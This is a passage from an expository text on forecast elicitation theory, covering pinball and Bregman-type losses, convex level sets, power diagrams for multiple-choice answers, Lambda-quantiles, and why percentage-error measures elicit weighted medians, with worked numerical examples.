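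For the α-quantile, take w = 1 and start the integral at y. When the report r is above the outcome y, the integrand is 1 − α all the way from y to r. When r is below y, the integrand is −α, and integrating backwards from y to r makes the result positive. Hence

L(r, y) = (1 − α)(r − y) if r ≥ y, and α(y − r) if r < y.

This is the pinball loss. For α = ½ it is half the absolute error, which elicits the median. For α = 0.9, each day of underestimate adds nine times as much loss as each day of overestimate. Under the parcel's distribution, the expected pinball loss for α = 0.9 is 1.89 at a report of 0 days, 1.29 at 1 day and 0.59 at 8 days, the 0.9-quantile. The expected V is −0.1 between 1 and 8 days and 0.1 beyond 8. It is never exactly zero, but the expected loss still has its minimum at 8 days, where the expected V changes sign.

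The same recipe gives a loss for the courier's share of late parcels. Integrating t b(y) − a(y) from a(y)/b(y) to r gives

L(r, y) = ½ b(y) (r − a(y)/b(y))²,

which is the squared error in the day's share, weighted by half the number of parcels that day. Without the weight b(y), the loss would elicit the average daily share, 0.2.

The weight w need not be positive everywhere. Steinwart and colleagues place an interval around each rational number between 0 and 1, with half-widths 1/5, 1/25, 1/125 and so on, and set w to 1 on these intervals and 0 elsewhere. The intervals have total length at most 1/2, so w is 0 on at least half of the range. The loss is still order sensitive, because between any two different reports there is a rational number, and w is positive around it.

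### When convex level sets are enough

Gneiting's paper listed the converse of the convexity test as an open question, that is, whether every property with convex level sets can be elicited by some loss. Lambert and his co-authors had proved a result of this kind for finitely many outcomes. In 2012 Lambert circulated a proof for a class of continuous densities. Steinwart and colleagues found a serious error in it, and in 2014 they gave a different proof for a larger class.

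Their theorem concerns all distributions that have a bounded density with respect to a fixed finite measure. Examples are all distributions on a finite set, or all bounded densities on the interval from 0 to 1. Let Γ be a real-valued property that is continuous and nowhere locally constant, which here means that arbitrarily small changes to any distribution with an interior value of Γ can raise that value and can also lower it. Then the following are equivalent:

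- every level set of Γ is convex;
- Γ has a bounded identification function;
- Γ is elicitable.

Under these conditions a non-negative, order-sensitive loss also exists. Apart from losses that change too abruptly with the report, every order-sensitive loss has the integral form above.

The mixture argument shows that elicitable properties have convex level sets. To get from convex level sets to an identification function, fix a value t and divide the distributions into those with Γ < t, Γ = t and Γ > t. The first and last groups are convex. Suppose the first were not, so that p and p′ both have Γ < t but some mixture m of them does not. Label them so that Γ(p) ≤ Γ(p′). If the two values are equal, the convex level set contains m, so Γ(m) < t, a contradiction. Otherwise, Γ goes continuously from below Γ(p′) at p to above it at m, so it equals Γ(p′) at some distribution p* between them. Since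 m lies between p* and p′, which are in the same convex level set, m is in that set too. Then Γ(m) = Γ(p′) < t, again a contradiction.

In finitely many dimensions, a hyperplane can always separate two disjoint convex sets. On the triangle, this hyperplane is a line with all distributions with Γ < t on one side and all those with Γ > t on the other. By continuity, none of these distributions lie on the line. A distribution with Γ = t must lie on the line, because small changes can move it to either side. The coefficients of the line's equation, one per outcome, are the numbers V(t, y). Repeating this for every t gives an identification function, and integrating that function gives a loss.

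With infinitely many outcomes, two steps become harder. First, the standard separation theorem requires at least one set to have an interior, and sets of probability distributions have none in the space of all signed measures, because every distribution has total mass 1. Lambert worked within the space of differences between distributions and measured distance by the largest gap between densities. This works when densities stay above some positive number, since a small change then leaves them positive. Steinwart and colleagues had to rework the argument for densities that can reach zero.

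Second, separation gives V(t, ·) for one t at a time and doesn't control how it changes with t. Exchanging the expectation and the integral requires V to be jointly measurable in t and y. Lambert tried to establish this by taking limits of the separating functions. The proof fails in infinitely many dimensions because a limit of functions of size 1 can have a smaller size there, unlike in finitely many dimensions.

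The separation argument also does not show how to compute V. For finitely many outcomes and a smooth property, Finocchiaro and Frongillo use a formula based on derivatives. They take a distribution whose correct report is r and mix in a small probability of outcome y. V(r, y) is the rate at which the property's value falls, a sign convention that makes V oriented. For the mean, mixing in probability ε of y changes the value by ε(y − r), so V(r, y) = r − y.

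The theorem's continuity condition excludes the rule that picks the smallest median. For a coin that gives 1 with probability q, the smallest median is 0 when q ≤ ½ and 1 when q > ½, so both level sets are convex. But no loss elicits the smallest median, because expected losses are continuous in q. If report 1 is better than report 0 for every q above ½, it is at least as good at ½, where 0 should be the only best report. The mode of a density is also discontinuous and has its own literature.

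Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. In the theorem, two distributions are close when the total difference between their densities is small. With unbounded outcomes, a tiny probability of an enormous value can move the mean by any amount, so the mean is not continuous. Squared error still elicits it for all distributions with finite variance.

The condition on constancy excludes properties with flat regions. One such property equals the mean up to 1, stays at 1 while the mean goes from 1 to 2, and equals the mean minus 1 after that. A linear function that is zero on a whole region of the triangle is zero everywhere, so no V(1, ·) can be zero on exactly the distributions where the property equals 1. Integrating t − y for t below 1 and t + 1 − y for t above 1 gives a loss that still elicits the property. Finocchiaro and Frongillo regard the condition as a technicality, since one can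 always merge reports afterwards.

The theorem covers only bounded densities on an interval, which excludes distributions with positive probability at a single point, such as those for rainfall. It also applies only to reports of a single number. *Open Problem* (Frongillo, Kash and Becker, 2016) describes the two basic questions, which statistics are elicitable and by which losses, as still open beyond "a widening frontier of special cases".

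### Losses that are convex in the report

The expected value of an order-sensitive loss has a single valley, but a learning algorithm minimizes a sum of losses over many observations, each with its own prediction. A sum of single-valley functions can have many valleys, and an algorithm that moves downhill can get stuck in one that isn't the lowest. A loss that is convex in the report avoids this problem when predictions depend linearly on the model's parameters, because the sum is then also convex in those parameters.

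Not every loss from the integral recipe is convex. For the mean of a 0–1 outcome, the weight w(t) = t² gives the loss r⁴/4 − r³/3 when the outcome is 1, which is concave for r between 0 and 2/3. For quantiles of an outcome with a density on an interval, a general weight replaces r and y in the pinball loss with g(r) and g(y), where g is increasing. For this loss to be convex in r, g must be concave when r < y and convex when r > y, so g must be linear. Steinwart and colleagues conclude that the pinball loss is essentially the only convex loss among the order-sensitive losses of this form.

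Finocchiaro and Frongillo proved that with finitely many outcomes, essentially every continuous, elicitable real-valued property can be elicited by a convex loss. They assume that the property is nowhere locally constant and has a bounded, oriented identification function V(r, y), where r is the report and y is the outcome. For each outcome, V must be continuous in r, have a continuous derivative except at finitely many reports, and not decrease near a report where it is zero.

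Their intuition is that every such property looks locally like a ratio of expectations. The level sets of a ratio are straight but need not be parallel, and its identification function r b(y) − a(y) increases with r, so its integral is convex. In general, the slope of the loss is the weight w(r) times the identification function V(r, y), and the loss is convex when this product increases with r for every outcome y. The proof has to find a single weight that meets this condition over the whole range of reports.

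Start with two outcomes and a report r between their values. Let f(r) > 0 be V at the outcome for which r is too high, and g(r) < 0 be V at the outcome for which r is too low. Now consider a mixture that puts probability a on the second outcome and 1 − a on the first, with a chosen to make r correct. Then (1 − a)f(r) + a g(r) = 0, so

g(r)/f(r) = 1 − 1/a.

A higher correct report needs more probability on the second outcome, so a increases with r, and so does g/f. The weight

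w(r) = 1/√(−f(r)g(r))

turns the two functions into √(−f/g) and −√(−g/f), both of which increase when g/f does.

For the mean of a 0–1 outcome, f(r) = r and g(r) = r − 1, so w(r) = 1/√(r(1 − r)). Integrating gives

L(r, 0) = arcsin √r − √(r(1 − r)), L(r, 1) = arcsin √(1 − r) − √(r(1 − r)).

This weight lies between the constant weight of squared error and the weight 1/(r(1 − r)) of the logarithmic loss. Andreas Buja and co-authors had found the loss earlier. Starting from the faulty weight t² gives the same result, because the construction cancels any factor that f and g share.

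With more outcomes, a single weight must work for all of them. If h is the derivative of log w, the product of w with a positive function f increases when h > −(log f)′, and the product with a negative function g increases when h < −(log(−g))′. At each report, h must therefore lie above every lower bound, which come from the positive functions, and below every upper bound, which come from the negative ones. Each lower bound is below each upper bound because g/f increases for every such pair. With finitely many outcomes, this leaves a gap between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, and the weight is the exponential of the integral of any suitable h in that gap. The midpoint is a natural choice, except near a report where some V(r, y) is zero and one of the bounds goes to infinity. There the proof uses an h closer to the other bound.

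Finocchiaro and Frongillo illustrate this with a property of three outcomes whose identification function is

V(r, 1) = r − 1, V(r, 2) = ½ + r − r², V(r, 3) = r.

Its level sets are lines that tilt as r changes. The second function rises until r = ½ and then falls, so integrating V without a weight gives a loss that is not convex. The choice h(r) = 4r − 1 stays within the bounds and gives the weight exp(2r² − r). Multiplied by this weight, all three functions increase with r, and the integrals of these products form a convex loss for the property.

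The result also applies to prediction markets in which traders take turns revising a public estimate. Each trader pays the loss of the new estimate minus the loss of the previous one. With a convex loss, traders can work out their best revision within a budget, and even traders with very little money can usefully take part.

Finocchiaro and Frongillo left open the case of infinitely many outcomes, where the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound may coincide and leave no room for h. Some important identification functions, including the median's, are also discontinuous.

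### Lambda-quantiles and the class of distributions

The variance becomes elicitable once the mean is known to be zero, so whether a property is elicitable can depend on which distributions are possible. Lambda-quantiles, which Marco Frittelli and co-authors introduced to finance in 2014, are another example. Banks often measure risk by a quantile of their losses at a fixed level, such as 0.99. A Lambda-quantile lets the level vary with the size of the loss. Let F(x) be the probability that the outcome is at most x, and let Λ be a function with values between 0 and 1. The left Λ-quantile is the infimum of all x with F(x) ≥ Λ(x), and the right Λ-quantile is the infimum of all x with F(x) > Λ(x). If Λ is constant, both are ordinary quantiles.

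Bellini and Liebrich (2026), in *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope*, examine when the level sets are convex if every distribution is allowed. For the left version, they are convex if Λ never drops suddenly just to the right of a point, which is true of every continuous Λ. For the right version, they can be non-convex even when Λ is continuous. Suppose that Λ is continuous and strictly increasing near a point a, and take points x₁ > x₂ > x₃ > … that approach a from above. Let F be a step function that lies slightly above Λ at the even-numbered points and slightly below it at the odd-numbered ones, and let G do the opposite. Both exceed Λ at points arbitrarily close to a, so both have the right Λ-quantile a. Their 50–50 mixture equals Λ at x₂, x₃ and so on. Between these points it stays flat while Λ rises, so it does not exceed Λ anywhere below x₁. The mixture's right Λ-quantile is therefore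 at least x₁, so the level set for a is not convex and no loss elicits this property on all distributions.

F and G cross Λ infinitely often near a. Bellini and Liebrich show that the difficulty disappears for distributions that cross it only once, lying strictly below Λ before some point q and strictly above it afterwards. The left and right versions then both equal q, and if the distributions have finite means, the property is elicitable for every measurable Λ, however irregular. The loss comes from the pinball construction, with the fixed level α replaced by Λ(t):

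L(r, y) = ∫ from y to r of (1{y ≤ t} − Λ(t)) dt.

Reporting r instead of q raises the expected loss by the integral of F(t) − Λ(t) from q to r. This integral is positive for r on either side of q, since F is above Λ to the right of q and below it to the left.

If F crosses Λ more than once, the Λ-quantile may not minimize this expected loss. Let Λ be 0.3 below 5 and 0.9 from 5 onwards, and let the outcome be 0 with probability 0.4 and 10 otherwise. The Λ-quantile is 0, because F(0) = 0.4 exceeds 0.3. But Λ jumps to 0.9 at 5 while F stays at 0.4, so F is below Λ from 5 until 10. Changing the report from 0 to 10 changes the expected loss by 5 × (0.4 − 0.3) + 5 × (0.4 − 0.9) = −2, so the forecaster does better by reporting 10. If the probability of 0 is 0.95 instead, F crosses Λ only once, and the same change raises the expected loss by 3.5.

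## 2009: finite sets of answers and power diagrams

Many questions come with a short list of answers. A forecaster may have to say which kind of weather is most likely, or whether the chance of frost is low, medium or high. Lambert and Shoham (2009) studied such questions in *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, with online questionnaires in mind. A respondent picks one answer to a question about a future event, and the payment depends on that answer and on what happens. Lambert and Shoham identified the questions for which some payment rule makes the truthful answer the best one.

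A property with finitely many values jumps from one to the next, so the theorem of Steinwart and colleagues on continuous properties doesn't apply. The mixture argument holds for any loss, so the level sets, or cells, must still be convex. But convexity is no longer enough, because the cells must also fit together in a particular way.

### Sites and weights

Choose finitely many points s₁, …, s_k, called sites, and give each site a number w_r, its weight. Assign every point p to the site for which

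|p − s_r|² − w_r

is smallest, where |·| is ordinary length. The result is a power diagram. The cell of a site contains all the points assigned to it, and points that tie belong to several cells. If the weights are all equal, every point goes to its nearest site, and the diagram is a Voronoi diagram. Raising one site's weight enlarges its cell at the expense of its neighbours.

The boundary between two cells is always flat. When the expressions for sites i and j are equal, |p|² cancels and leaves

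2(s_j − s_i) · p = (|s_j|² − w_j) − (|s_i|² − w_i),

which is linear in p. The boundary is perpendicular to the line through the two sites, and changing the weights slides it along that line.

Lambert and Shoham proved that, with finitely many outcomes, a property with finitely many values is elicitable exactly when its level sets form a power diagram on the simplex. The diagram's sites can lie outside the simplex, so they need not be distributions.

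### From a loss to sites, and back

Let l(r) be the vector of losses for report r, with one entry per outcome. The expected loss is then l(r) · p. Put a site at −l(r)/2. Expanding the squared distance from p to this site gives

|p + l(r)/2|² = |p|² + l(r) · p + |l(r)|²/4,

and therefore

l(r) · p + |p|² = |p − (−l(r)/2)|² − |l(r)|²/4.

The left side is the expected loss plus |p|², and |p|² is the same for every report. The right side is the squared distance from p to the site, minus a weight of |l(r)|²/4. So the report with the lowest expected loss is the one whose cell contains p, and the level sets form a power diagram.

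The same algebra turns sites and weights into a loss. Let s_r(y) be the coordinate of s_r that belongs to outcome y, and define

L(r, y) = |s_r|² − w_r − 2s_r(y).

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the expected loss is |s_r|² − w_r − 2s_r · p, which equals |p − s_r|² − w_r − |p|². This loss is lowest for exactly those reports whose cells contain p. Frongillo and Kash use this argument to prove a more general theorem, in which the private information need not be a probability distribution.

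According to *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017), Lambert's later work described the cells as the intersection of the simplex with an ordinary Voronoi diagram. This is equivalent to the power-diagram description. Suppose the sites lie in the plane of the triangle, and each site r is lifted straight up to a height h_r. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared distance from every point of the triangle grows by h_r². If h_r² = K − w_r, where K is at least as large as every weight, the squared distance to each lifted site equals the original squared distance minus w_r, plus the constant K. Adding the same constant for every site doesn't change which site is nearest, so the power diagram on the triangle is a flat slice through an ordinary Voronoi diagram in space. The abstract of a talk at Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop* gives the condition in this form and calls it "a stronger condition than convexity".

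### The shadows of a roof

With finitely many reports, the Bayes risk over the triangle looks like a roof made of flat panels, each part of one report's sheet. The level set of a report is the region of the triangle directly below its panel. Conversely, any concave roof with finitely many flat panels is the Bayes risk of some loss. If we extend the panel of report r over the whole triangle, L(r, y) is its height above the corner for outcome y.

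A division of the triangle is therefore elicitable exactly when there is a concave roof over it that folds along every boundary and nowhere else. The computer scientist Franz Aurenhammer proved in 1987 that a division into flat-sided cells is the projection of a convex polyhedron exactly when it is a power diagram. Frongillo and Kash describe their version of Lambert and Shoham's theorem as essentially a restatement of his results. Finocchiaro and colleagues later applied Aurenhammer's theorem to piecewise-linear losses, which allow a continuum of reports but can have the same kind of roof.

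### Guessing or abstaining

Suppose tomorrow will bring sun, rain or snow, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the forecaster must guess which. Under the 0–1 loss, the losses for guessing sun are (0, 1, 1), which gives a site at (0, −½, −½) with weight ½. The other two sites have the same weight, so the power diagram is a Voronoi diagram.

*Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2018) uses simpler sites for the same diagram, the three corners of the triangle. The squared distance from p to the sun corner is |p|² + 1 − 2p₁, so the nearest corner belongs to the most likely outcome. Each cell is a kite with one vertex at its corner, one at the centre of the triangle and two at the midpoints of the adjacent sides.

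Suppose the forecaster may also abstain, for a loss of ½ whatever the weather. Guessing sun has an expected loss of 1 − p₁, which is below ½ exactly when p₁ is above ½. The cell for sun is the triangle where p₁ is at least ½, and rain and snow have triangles of the same size at their corners. The forecaster abstains in the upside-down triangle between them, which is also the same size and has its vertices at the midpoints of the large triangle's sides. Learning algorithms that may decline to classify an example often target this loss.

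The power diagram keeps the corner sites with weight 0 and adds a site for abstaining at the centre, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The squared distance from p to the centre is |p|² − ⅓. With equal weights, p would lie in the centre's cell whenever no outcome had a probability above ⅔, which is the right rule if the loss for abstaining is ⅓. If that loss is c, the centre's weight is ⅔ − 2c, and the forecaster abstains when no probability exceeds 1 − c.

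| Cost of abstaining | Weight of the centre site | Abstain if no probability exceeds | Cell for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | A hexagon |
| 1/2 | −1/3 | 1/2 | The triangle that joins the midpoints of the sides |
| 0.6 | −8/15 | 0.4 | A smaller triangle around the centre |
| 2/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 | The centre only |

If the loss for abstaining is more than ⅔, abstaining is never optimal, because the most likely of three outcomes always has a probability of at least ⅓.

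### The second most likely outcome

A loss can elicit the most likely outcome, but no loss can elicit the second most likely, because its level sets aren't all convex. For example, rain is second under both (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), but last under their even mixture, (0.35, 0.3, 0.35). The level set for rain consists of two triangles that touch only at the centre.

A client who wants the second most likely outcome can ask for a ranking of all three outcomes instead. The loss is the position (1, 2 or 3) of the outcome that occurs. The expected loss is lowest when the forecaster ranks the outcomes from most to least likely. The six loss vectors are the rearrangements of (1, 2, 3), so they all have the same length, and the sites form a regular hexagon with equal weights. The Voronoi cells of these sites cut the triangle into six pieces, one for each ranking. The second most likely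 outcome cannot be elicited directly because each of its level sets combines two opposite pieces.

A similar problem arises with preferences. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2019), in *Coarse Preference Elicitation*, consider a planner who wants to know only part of how a person ranks some alternatives. They find that, in one standard framework, the planner can learn this if and only if it can be elicited by offering a list of menus and giving the person their choice from one menu picked at random. Suppose the planner wants to know which of three alternatives is second-best. A person who ranks A > B > C and one who ranks C > B > A both put B second, but they choose differently from every menu with at least two items. No choice from such a menu suits them both, so no list of menus can elicit the second-best alternative.

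### Convex cells that do not fit together

When the loss for abstaining is 0.6, three other cells surround the triangular cell for abstaining. Sun and rain share a boundary on the line p₁ = p₂, and the other two pairs have similar boundaries. The three boundaries would meet at the centre if extended inwards.

They have to meet for any loss, unless they are parallel. The sheets for sun and rain have equal heights along one line, and the sheets for rain and snow have equal heights along another. Where these lines cross, all three sheets have the same height, so the line for sun and snow passes through the same point. If the first two lines are parallel, so is the third. The crossing can lie inside the middle cell, where abstaining is better than any of the three guesses, but the boundaries outside that cell still lie on lines that pass through the crossing.

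A small change to the rule breaks this condition while keeping every cell convex. As before, the forecaster abstains if no probability exceeds 0.4 and otherwise names an outcome whose probability does. Two outcomes can exceed 0.4 at once. Instead of naming the likelier one, let rain take precedence over sun, snow over rain, and sun over snow. The cells are

- sun: p₁ ≥ 0.4 and p₂ ≤ 0.4;
- rain: p₂ ≥ 0.4 and p₃ ≤ 0.4;
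- snow: p₃ ≥ 0.4 and p₁ ≤ 0.4;
- abstain: all three probabilities at most 0.4.

Linear inequalities define each cell, so all four are convex. They cover the triangle and overlap only on their boundaries, forming a pinwheel with three blades around a central triangle. The boundary between sun and rain lies on the line p₂ = 0.4, the one between rain and snow on p₃ = 0.4, and the one between snow and sun on p₁ = 0.4. The first two lines cross at (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which isn't on the third. The division is therefore not a power diagram, and no loss elicits this rule.

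Another defect of the pinwheel is that one straight edge of the rain cell borders both sun and abstain, so a corner of each lies partway along it. In a power diagram, neighbouring cells always meet along a complete edge of each. Frongillo and Kash reject a similar example for this reason.

But repairing this defect does not make the pinwheel elicitable. Keep the middle triangle, and let the boundary between sun and rain run from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.55, 0.45, 0) instead of to (0.6, 0.4, 0). Turn the other two boundaries in the same way. The cells are still convex, and they now meet edge to edge. The boundaries lie on the lines

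9p₁ − 11p₂ + 4p₃ = 0,

4p₁ + 9p₂ − 11p₃ = 0,

−11p₁ + 4p₂ + 9p₃ = 0.

If the lines met at a common point, adding their equations would give 2(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) = 0 there, but the probabilities add up to 1. The lines aren't parallel either, so this division fails too.

Three cells meet at each interior corner of the repaired pinwheel, the smallest number possible. Mathematicians call such divisions simple. Borgwardt and Frongillo recall that every simple division of a whole space of three or more dimensions is a power diagram, but in the plane some simple divisions are not. The theorem doesn't apply to forecasts with four or more outcomes, because distributions fill only a simplex, not the whole space. If a division of the tetrahedron has a pinwheel on the face where the fourth outcome is impossible, no loss elicits it, whatever its cells look like elsewhere.

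### Two outcomes and ordered answers

With two outcomes, the simplex is a line segment, and convex cells are intervals. Every division into intervals has a loss that elicits it. Let q be the probability of the event, and let the cut points be t₁ < t₂ < … < t_{k−1}. The lowest answer has a loss of zero. Each cut point t below an answer adds t − 1 to that answer's loss if the event happens and t if it doesn't. Moving up past t changes the expected loss by t − q, which is negative exactly when q is above t. The forecaster therefore minimizes expected loss by choosing the answer whose interval contains q.

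For example, suppose an event is "unlikely" when its probability is below 0.2, "possible" between 0.2 and 0.6, and "likely" above 0.6.

| Answer | Loss if the event happens | Loss if not | Expected loss at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Likely | −1.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Multiplying the penalty at each cut point by its own positive number does not change which answer is best. A client who especially wants to separate "possible" from "likely" can give the cut at 0.6 a large multiplier.

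The same construction works for more outcomes if the answers have a natural order and the boundaries don't cross inside the simplex. Suppose the parcel company asks whether the mean delay is under 1 day, between 1 and 3 days, or over 3 days. On the triangle, the boundaries are two parallel lines. For each line that an answer lies beyond, the loss includes a term equal to that line's cut point (1 or 3 days) minus the actual delay. The expected value of this term is the cut point minus the mean delay, so choosing an answer beyond the line lowers the expected loss exactly when the mean is also beyond it. Lambert and Shoham gave ordered answers special attention as a common case. The pinwheel's difficulty cannot arise here because the cells form a chain, so no loop of neighbours imposes a further condition.

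### Testing a division with a linear program

With many answers and outcomes, checking every loop of neighbours by hand is impractical. Borgwardt and Frongillo reduce the test to a linear program, a standard type of problem in which all the conditions on the unknowns are linear. They first drop the last probability, since the others determine it. The input describes each cell i by one inequality for each neighbour j,

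a_ij · p ≤ g_ij.

In a power diagram, the same boundary has the inequality

(s_j − s_i) · p ≤ γ_j − γ_i, where γ_i = (|s_i|² − w_i)/2.

Two inequalities describe the same side of the same boundary exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other. The program therefore looks for sites s_i, numbers γ_i and multipliers λ_ij that satisfy

λ_ij a_ij = s_j − s_i,

λ_ij g_ij = γ_j − γ_i,

λ_ij ≥ 1

for every pair of neighbouring cells. There is nothing to minimise, and the only question is whether a solution exists. Without the last condition, the program could set every multiplier to zero and put all the sites at one point. Requiring multipliers of at least 1, rather than merely positive ones, excludes no power diagram, because all the unknowns can grow by a common factor without moving any boundary.

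If there is a solution, the weights are w_i = |s_i|² − 2γ_i, and the formula that turns sites and weights into a loss gives a loss that elicits the property. If there is no solution, the property is not elicitable. Any linear programming software can run the test. For rational input, the running time is at most polynomial in the total number of digits in the input.

In terms of losses, the program requires the difference in expected loss between two neighbouring answers to be a positive multiple of the function that defines their boundary. For the first pinwheel, with positive multipliers λ, μ and ν, this means

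L(sun; p) − L(rain; p) = λ(p₂ − 0.4),

L(rain; p) − L(snow; p) = μ(p₃ − 0.4),

L(snow; p) − L(sun; p) = ν(p₁ − 0.4).

The left sides add up to zero, so λp₂ + μp₃ + νp₁ must equal 0.4(λ + μ + ν) everywhere on the triangle. At the three corners, λp₂ + μp₃ + νp₁ equals ν, λ and μ, so the multipliers must be equal. The equation then becomes λ = 1.2λ, so λ = 0, which violates the program's constraints.

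The program uses only the boundaries inside the simplex. Two cells of a power diagram may touch outside the simplex but not inside it, and the program has no condition for such a pair. Borgwardt and Frongillo show that the missing condition cannot cause a false positive. The cells of the power diagram satisfy all the inequalities of the given cells, and possibly others, so each lies within the corresponding given cell. Since both sets of cells cover the simplex without overlapping, the two sets are identical.

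The multipliers also determine how many losses elicit the same property. When the property is the most likely of three outcomes, the three cells meet at the centre, which forces all three multipliers to be equal. Every loss for this property is therefore a positive constant times the 0–1 loss, plus a term that depends only on the outcome. Frongillo and Kash prove the corresponding result for every simple power diagram. The mean, by contrast, has a different loss for every strictly convex function.

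With a loss of ½ for abstaining, however, the cells for sun, rain and snow share no edges, and each has its own multiplier. If abstaining costs nothing, the client can let the forecaster bet at even odds, with different stakes for sun, rain and snow. A bet on sun is worth taking exactly when p₁ is above ½, whatever the stake, so changing the stakes does not change the level sets.

Aurenhammer had earlier found a faster test for simple divisions, but it needs a complete record of which faces meet. The linear program needs only the inequalities, though Borgwardt and Frongillo warn that there is typically no efficient way to find them if the input lists the corners of each cell instead. They also apply the program to peer prediction, in which the client never learns the truth and pays respondents by comparing their reports. Each respondent receives a private signal, such as an impression of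 a hotel's quality, and the program tests whether the sets of beliefs that go with the signals form a power diagram.

No loss based on a single outcome can elicit answers whose cells have curved boundaries. Whether the variance is high or low is one such question, because the boundary between the two answers curves on the triangle. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* shows that the same question can be elicitable if the loss depends on two independent draws, Y and Y′, from the distribution. If "high" means a variance above t, the loss can be t for the answer "high" and ½(Y − Y′)² for "low". The expected value of ½(Y − Y′)² is the variance, so "low" is the better answer exactly when the variance is below t. The boundary can curve because expected loss is quadratic in the probabilities of a single draw. Expected loss is still linear in the probabilities of pairs of outcomes, and Lambert's Voronoi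 condition holds in that larger space.

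## 2011: which losses fit means, quantiles and expectiles

When Gneiting's paper on point forecasts appeared in a journal in 2011, the theory of losses was decades old, but working forecasters made little use of it. Clients asked for "a forecast" of sales or inflation without saying whether they wanted a mean, a median or something else, then compared the answers by several error measures at once. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives the example of the Livingston survey, the oldest continuous survey of economists' expectations, which asks only for "your forecast" of inflation. Businesses especially favored the absolute percentage error, |r − y|/y. In three surveys published between 1995 and 2007 that Gneiting collected, 44% to 52% of respondents used it.

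### A contest with three winners

In Gneiting's simulated market, a pessimist who always reports 0.05 beats an informed forecaster on absolute error. A third competitor, an optimist, always reports 5. Each day's variance σ² is 0.05, plus 0.2 times the previous day's value, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, so calm and turbulent spells alternate around an average value of 1. The simulation also compares the competitors on two more error measures. The relative error in the last column is |r − y|/r, which divides by the report r instead of the outcome y.

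| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, reports the mean σ² | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Informed, adapts the report to each measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Among the first three forecasters, the pessimist wins on percentage error by a factor of 18 and the optimist wins on relative error, though neither knows anything about the market. The informed forecaster loses to them because he reports the mean, which is the wrong report for every measure here except squared error. The forecaster in the last row has the same information but reports the median under absolute error and 2.366σ² under relative error. Under percentage error, that forecaster reports 10⁻¹⁰ and beats all the others.

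### What percentage errors elicit

A general rule explains these odd reports. Suppose a loss L elicits some property, and multiply it by a positive weight w(y) that depends only on the outcome. The expected loss becomes

Σ p(y) w(y) L(r, y),

which is, up to a constant factor, the expected loss under a new distribution with probabilities proportional to p(y)w(y). The weighted loss therefore elicits the same property of the reweighted distribution.

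Absolute percentage error is absolute error with the weight 1/y, so it elicits the median after each probability is divided by its outcome. Relative error can be written as y · |1/r − 1/y|. The second factor elicits the median, because taking reciprocals only reverses the order of the outcomes. The first factor, y, is a weight, so relative error elicits the median after each probability is multiplied by its outcome.

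For example, suppose a bakery sells 1, 4 or 10 wedding cakes in a week, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Dividing each probability by its outcome gives weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03. The first weight is 70% of the total, so the weighted median, which is the best report under percentage error, is 1 cake. Multiplying each probability by its outcome instead gives weights of 0.3, 1.6 and 3. The last weight is 61% of the total, so the weighted median is 10 cakes.

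| Loss | Property it elicits | Best report for the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Squared percentage error, (r − y)²/y² | Mean, with weights 1/y² | 1.31 |
| Absolute percentage error | Median, with weights 1/y | 1 |
| Absolute error | Median | 4 |
| Squared error | Mean | 4.9 |
| Relative error | Median, with weights y | 10 |

A bakery that rewards its planner for a low percentage error will therefore run out of cakes in most weeks. The problem is worse in the simulated market, where values near zero are so common that the weights 1/y have an infinite total and the report shrinks towards zero.

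Gneiting's remedy was to announce the loss or name the property to be forecast. A client who does this can still use several measures of accuracy if they all elicit the requested property. If a contest uses losses that elicit different properties, he argued, entrants should be allowed to submit a different forecast for each property.

### The families for quantiles and expectiles

A client who names the property needs to know which losses elicit it. For the mean these are the Bregman losses. For the α-quantile they are

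L(r, y) = (1{y ≤ r} − α)(g(r) − g(y)),

where g is an increasing function. The pinball loss has g(r) = r. William Thomson in 1979 and Marco Saerens in 2000 showed that there are essentially no others. In Gneiting's version of the theorem, a perfect report costs nothing and no report costs less, and the loss is continuous in r, with a continuous derivative wherever r differs from y. Then the α-quantile is a best report for every distribution on a bounded range exactly when the loss has this form and g never decreases. If g is strictly increasing, the loss elicits the quantile for all distributions under which g(Y) has a finite mean. A bounded g, such as the arctangent, therefore works even for distributions so heavy-tailed that they have no mean.

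Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced expectiles in 1987. The τ-expectile is the number x that satisfies

τ E(Y − x)₊ = (1 − τ) E(x − Y)₊,

where (·)₊ replaces negative values by zero. The left side contains the average amount by which the outcome exceeds x, and the right side the average amount by which it falls short. With τ = ½ the two amounts must be equal, which gives the mean.

For the bakery, the 0.9-quantile is 10 because the cumulative probability first reaches 0.9 at 10 cakes. The 0.9-expectile is 8.5. The outcome exceeds 8.5 only when it is 10, by 1.5 cakes with probability 0.3, for an average excess of 0.45. It falls short by 7.5 cakes with probability 0.3 and by 4.5 with probability 0.4, for an average shortfall of 4.05, which is nine times the average excess. If the outcome in the best weeks were 20 cakes instead of 10, all quantiles below the 0.7 level would stay the same,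 but every expectile would rise.

Gneiting proved that, under the same smoothness conditions, the losses for the τ-expectile are asymmetric versions of the Bregman losses:

L(r, y) = |1{y ≤ r} − τ| (f(y) − f(r) − f′(r)(y − r)),

with f convex. If f is strictly convex, the loss elicits the expectile whenever Y and f(Y) have finite means. Where f is smooth, the slope of the expected loss in r is

f″(r) [(1 − τ) E(r − Y)₊ − τ E(Y − r)₊],

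and the bracket is zero exactly at the expectile.

### Every loss as a mixture of decisions

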